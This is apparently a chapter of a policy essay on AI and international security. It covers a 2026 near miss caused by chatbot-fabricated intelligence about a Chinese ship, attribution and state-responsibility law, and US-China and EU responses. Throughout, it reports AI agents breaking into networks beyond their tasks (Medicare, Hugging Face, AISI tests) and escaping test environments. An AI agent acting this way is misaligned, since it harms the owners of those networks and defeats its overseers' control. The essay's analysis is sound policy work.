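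The near miss that Alpert cited happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, when a false intelligence report brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot used for the report had not recommended force, and no one had asked it about using force. Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), published by CNN on 18 September, attributes the account to four people familiar with the episode.

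An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot for intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Schuler observes that the familiar format apparently made the faulty analysis look like a conventional report.

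The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

One of CNN's sources said that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The first claim is easier to accept than the second, because the sources could only guess whether China would have answered a boarding with force. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN's account therefore depends on anonymous sources, though there were four of them.

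An earlier case suggests that it might not have. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. China angrily demanded an apology and did not get one, but nobody fired a shot. However, the inspection took place in port with China's consent. If armed Americans had boarded a ship at sea during a war, someone on either side would have been more likely to start shooting.

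The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence services can make this kind of mistake without AI. A human analyst might have misread the manifest in 2026 too. But AI let one person turn a guess into a finished report quickly. Writing such a report used to take enough work that the analyst or a colleague had a chance to notice a weak point.

Faster analysis can produce more false alarms even if each analysis is fairly reliable. Suppose an AI system checks 50,000 ship manifests a year and five of them list weapons parts. If it catches all five but wrongly flags one innocent ship in 1,000, it will raise about 50 false alarms, so about 10 of every 11 alarms will be wrong. People can handle that if they treat an alarm as a reason to look again, but not if the alarm reaches them as a finished report that seems to have been checked already.

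TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* adds that analysts reportedly face growing pressure to use AI to issue reports faster. Officials also told CNN that the military had had other problems with information made up by AI. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy in January 2026 to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models. Different parts of the government used different tools and safety rules, and Schuler reports that they had no single standard for verifying AI output.

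The officials stopped the boarding by going back to the original intelligence. A rule requiring every report to identify which claims came from AI and link them to the evidence would make that check easier. It would also take time to follow. Officials have that time when the target is a slow cargo ship, but they might not if a chatbot misread an intrusion into a missile-warning network.

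## Who answers for an attack nobody ordered

The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship only had to check their own side's work, but the victim of a cyber operation has to establish who carried it out and on whose behalf. This is called attribution.

Investigators try to identify the machine behind an attack, then the people who used it, then the state, if any, they worked for. Logs and internet addresses can lead to a machine. Finding the people takes other evidence, such as payment records, reused passwords or a company that recognises its customer. Linking them to a government often takes spies or intercepted messages. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), written jointly by European and Chinese experts, distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution. A government can publicly blame another for political reasons, but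 only legal attribution can establish that a state broke international law.

Finding a human hacker usually shows who chose to break in, but finding the person who was using an AI agent may not. Someone who traced the Medicare break-in to an OpenAI researcher would have found a person who had asked for information about spending on medicines rather than for a break-in.

*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) examines this gap in the law of armed conflict. Under that law, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. A civilian who lays a mine takes a direct part, even if the mine explodes days later, because that person decided in advance what it would do. But when a civilian gives a team of agents a broad goal and leaves, the agents choose the targets and methods. The existing test would treat this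 civilian like a weapons designer, who takes no direct part. Saito and colleagues note that none of the technical AI governance instruments they examined records how much the person decided at launch. Such a record would also help in peacetime, because it would show whether the person ordered the agents to hack something or to look something up.

Identifying the agent can be hard too. *How to Count AIs* points out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what appears to be a single agent often consists of several instances running on different models. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. Tracing one account to its owner would not show whether the owner knew what the account was doing.

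AI agents make it easier to establish intent, which is one part of attribution. A human hacker's intentions are rarely recorded, but OpenAI and Anthropic could read their agents' instructions and much of their reasoning afterwards. The victim has no such access, so the developer, which has the most reason to call a break-in an accident, also holds the best evidence that it was one.

### The outages of November 2026

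Sometimes there is no attacker to find. In mid-November 2026, several American institutions had computer failures within about a week. Microsoft's email service went down for users around the world. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA also had failures.

Many people suspected the outages were connected. *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages* (Sellers, 2026) begins its inquiry into the odds with Ian Fleming's line that the third time is "enemy action". *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) quotes an internet analyst who called the public mood "hysteria".

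*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), lists the known causes, all routine technical problems: a hidden defect in a network fix at Microsoft, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and an internal update at Apple. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hostile actors had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its failure.

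AI played an indirect part in at least one case by helping to find the PHP flaws that set off a rush of repairs in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems did not come back up as expected after that patching. Urgent repairs can therefore cause several failures in the same week without an attacker, and calculating the odds as if those failures were unrelated makes coincidence look less likely than it is.

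The suspicion did little harm, partly because the operators could trace several of the failures to changes they had made. Unexplained files left by an intruder would have been harder to trace. A real attack, the break-in at the CIA, happened the same month. AI is making attacks and emergency repairs more common, so a government that sees a system fail now has more reason to suspect an enemy and more innocent explanations to rule out.

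### When an act counts as a state's own

State responsibility is the set of international rules on when an act counts as a state's own and what the state then owes. The main text is a set of articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as binding custom, although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible if an act is legally its own and breaches one of its obligations. It must then stop the act and make good the harm through repair, compensation or an apology.

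The acts of state organs, such as ministries, armies and intelligence services, are acts of the state. This holds even when an official exceeds their authority or disobeys orders, if they act in an official capacity.

A private person's acts count as a state's if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. This test is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make their abuses American acts. The United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

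A state can also become responsible for an act afterwards if it treats the act as its own, though ordinary approval is not enough. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, apparently without orders. Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the International Court of Justice held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state.

Finally, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. The leading case began in 1946, when mines in Albanian waters killed more than 40 British sailors. The court never established who had laid the mines, but held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. Under this duty of due diligence, a state is responsible for its own failure to act. The duty may suit cases involving AI agents better than the other tests, because a victim can invoke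 it without knowing who gave the agent its task.

Writers disagree about how well these rules fit autonomous software. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent, which automated defence removes. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) in effect replies that the rules on organs and on control do not depend on whether a person or a machine performed the act. The second argument is legally stronger, because the test for organs depends on who fielded the system and due diligence depends on what a government knew. Intent matters more to how angry the victim is, which affects what happens next.

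### Whether entering a network breaks a rule

An intrusion can be a state's own act and still be lawful. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts governments' views into three camps. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another country violates that country's sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by legal experts, and most Western states count an intrusion as a violation only if it causes physical damage or loss of functionality, or interferes with inherently governmental functions. Britain does not accept that international law contains a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

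These views reflect each state's interests, since states that hack a great deal want room to do so and states that are mostly targets want protection. Kurosaki argues that AI is changing where those interests lie, because a thief can copy a model's weights without damaging anything. Britain and the United States would struggle to call such a theft unlawful under the positions that protect their own spying.

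The injured state's options depend on who is responsible for the attack. It can always use retorsion, unfriendly but lawful steps such as expelling diplomats or cancelling contracts. If another state has broken international law, the injured state may also take countermeasures against it, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as disabling its servers. Countermeasures must be proportionate, stay below the use of force and aim to make the other state comply with the law. A state that takes them against the wrong state breaks international law itself.

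The plea of necessity allows a state to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril when it has no other way to do so. The state does not need to know who is behind the danger, but the plea is narrow, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends. Force in self-defence is lawful only against an armed attack.

### A company's agent in an ally's network

The Medicare break-in is a real example. OpenAI is not an organ of the American state, and nothing suggests that the US government instructed the company or adopted the AI agent's actions as its own.

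The remaining basis for holding the United States responsible is due diligence, a state's duty to stop harmful cyber operations from its territory. The American government could hardly have stopped an intrusion in June that OpenAI disclosed to Australia in September. The *Tallinn Manual* also limits the duty to operations with serious consequences, which reading statistics did not have, and does not require states to monitor networks in advance. Some governments doubt that the duty binds them in cyberspace at all.

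According to an article on the website Just Security, states arguably have a broader duty to prevent or mitigate harm abroad from AI agents developed on their territory, including harm from malfunctions. On that view, the American position weakened over the summer of 2026. After several companies had disclosed such break-ins, any government could foresee more of them, and one that required nothing of its laboratories would find it harder to claim that it was surprised. But this general knowledge is still different from knowing about a particular break-in.

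Australia therefore had no good case against the United States and no right to take countermeasures. It could pursue OpenAI under Australian law. The law firm Mallesons advises that organisations in Australia will often be liable for what their AI agents do. Australia could also ask the US government for help with evidence, or use retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts), such as excluding the company from government work. Albanese's complaint to the company and his task force were consistent with this legal position.

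### The same agent in a rival's network

The same law would apply if the agent had entered a Chinese ministry instead. Alliances do not affect attribution, and a national law that obliges companies to help the intelligence services does not prove that the services ordered a particular break-in. Only the victim's beliefs would differ, as in Alpert's example of a Chinese agent in Australia.

A government can weaken its own denials of responsibility by authorising private hacking. In 2026 President Trump authorised vetted private companies to hack foreign criminal networks. Such a company may be exercising governmental authority or following government instructions, and in either case its authorised operations would be acts of the United States. If its AI agent strayed from a criminal's server into a Chinese hospital's network, American lawyers could argue that the company had lawful instructions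 and that the state does not answer for every departure from them. Chinese lawyers could reply that the company was exercising the state's authority, which would make the United States responsible even if the company exceeded its instructions. A second article on Just Security warns that agents that slip out of control during government operations could do much more harm than OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

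If the attack cannot be legally attributed to the United States, China could still use retorsion (unfriendly but lawful measures), and might plead necessity if the agent was about to cut power to the hospital. Its most useful step would be to tell Washington that an agent on American territory is attacking a hospital, because the American government could then no longer say that it was unaware. If Washington could stop the agent and did not, most supporters of a binding due diligence rule would allow China to take countermeasures against that failure.

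A defending AI agent that strikes back would have to establish within seconds what kind of wrong has occurred and who is responsible for it. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* finds automated responses highly problematic because such systems seem unable to do this. An agent that only cuts its own network's connection to the attacker avoids the problem, because disconnecting is lawful whoever the attacker is.

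### A military agent that exceeds its orders

Legal attribution is simple when an army's AI agent exceeds its orders. If the agent is told to map a rival's telephone network and shuts it down instead, the shutdown is the state's act, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they disobey. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* judges legality mainly by effects and treats such systems as tools of the people who use them, so a commander cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the system.

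Britain came close to a real case of this kind. AISI is part of the British government, so its test agents' unsanctioned actions were probably acts of the British state, even though AISI was testing safety. They less clearly broke an international rule, because AISI found no harm and neither Britain nor the United States, where GitHub is based, has accepted that unauthorised access alone violates sovereignty.

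A telephone shutdown would meet the *Tallinn Manual*'s test because it causes a loss of functionality. The injured state could demand that it end, claim compensation and take countermeasures if the other state refused. Lawyers disagree about accidents that do far more damage. When the *Tallinn* experts considered a spying operation that unexpectedly cripples critical systems, most thought that only its scale and effects determined whether it was an armed attack, while others thought that intention mattered. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, discusses intention and causation as the issues that AI complicates. Even on the majority's view, a state may use force only when necessary, which it rarely would be once the other state had admitted the mistake and switched off the agent.

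Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language for autonomous cyber weapons that could leave victims of an attack nobody ordered worse off than under existing law. A state would be responsible for harm its system causes within the limits of its authorisation. It would avoid responsibility if it showed that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits and that its human control over the system had scored above a threshold. Under existing law, a state is responsible for what its soldiers do even when they exceed their orders.

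The threshold would at least make the excuse hard to use. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how well the state can understand, predict, override and audit the system with how much time it has to intervene. Under the proposal's weights, a state needs a score of 0.875 if the target most likely to be civilian has an 85 per cent chance of being so, and 0.98 if that target is certainly civilian. A hypothetical well-run system scores 0.91, and Stuxnet scores 0.44. But the weights are illustrative, and the state claiming the excuse would hold most of the evidence for its own score.

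Rival states have avoided war after this kind of accident. On 9 March 2022 India fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. It admitted this two days later, blamed a technical malfunction and eventually dismissed three officers. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation but did not retaliate, surely in part because nobody had died.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

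Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council published nearly the same sentences with "AI" instead. Neither sentence about the channel defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries will also speed up work on military crisis communications.

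The agreement disappointed people who wanted more. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes US trade representative Jamieson Greer as saying the meeting produced "no specific new AI developments".

The channel would have changed little in the known break-ins. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended, and a government cannot pass on information its companies do not yet have. If the Medicare agent had entered a Chinese website, the channel would have helped only after OpenAI told Washington. The channel therefore needs a domestic rule requiring companies to report quickly to their own government.

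Officials must also be willing to use a hotline. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in 2022, yet Pakistan waited two days for an explanation of the Indian missile that landed on its territory. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A spy agency could also use a hotline to pass off an operation as an accident. Still, an early message that names the AI agent, its task and the addresses it used gives the victim something to check, and a government that sent a false one would be less credible the next time. A hotline is therefore worth having even between governments that distrust each other.

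### Statements on human control

The promises of November 2026 are weaker. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China said that the two countries should keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. A narrower promise was put in writing in November 2024, when both governments published accounts in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

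The known cases show that "involved" can mean very little. Before officials stopped the operation, people had asked the chatbot about the Chinese ship, circulated its report and prepared the boarding, which would have been enough to satisfy Bessent's version of the promise. The 2026 break-ins were not military decisions. The promise would matter most for defensive software that strikes back without approval, but neither government has said whether the promise covers cyber operations, and neither could tell from outside whether the other was keeping it.

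### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Union has the most detailed written rules. Its AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to study and limit the dangers those models pose, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. That month it sent questions to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. The Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and demanded more, including information on whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

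The European Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

Lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act covers an agent that escapes during testing, because the Act exempts research and testing. In Euronews's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry called it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped during development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports an unnamed official as saying that the Commission will not police testing, but that the Act applies once an escaped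 model affects the European market. Under the official's reading, the same careless test may or may not break the law, depending on where the agent ends up.

The Act's powers came too late for the Hugging Face attack in July. If they had existed then, the threat of a fine might have made OpenAI's staff less willing to let a test continue after an alarm. They would have helped Australia less, because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents to European authorities, not Australian ones, and viewing some statistics might not count as serious. The Act also excludes systems built only for military use. It may help relations between states mainly indirectly, because a government that inspects its laboratories can show a foreign victim that it took care.

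### Joint tests of interacting agents

Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva noted in 2025 that there was no framework for testing different companies' agents together. No published agreement between the United States and China provides one. One small precedent is that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, though they examined the models separately and not as interacting agents.

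Such tests would probably not have prevented the Medicare break-in, which involved a single agent, or the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI could have tested all the agents itself. They would help more against the spiral between attacking and defending agents, because they could measure each side's response factor.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to joint tests, because an army that brings its real cyber agent shows its rival how the agent works, and the rival learns little from a harmless substitute. Companies and governments could start with civilian agents that manage power, traffic or water. They would need better containment than in 2026, when most of the known break-ins began as tests.
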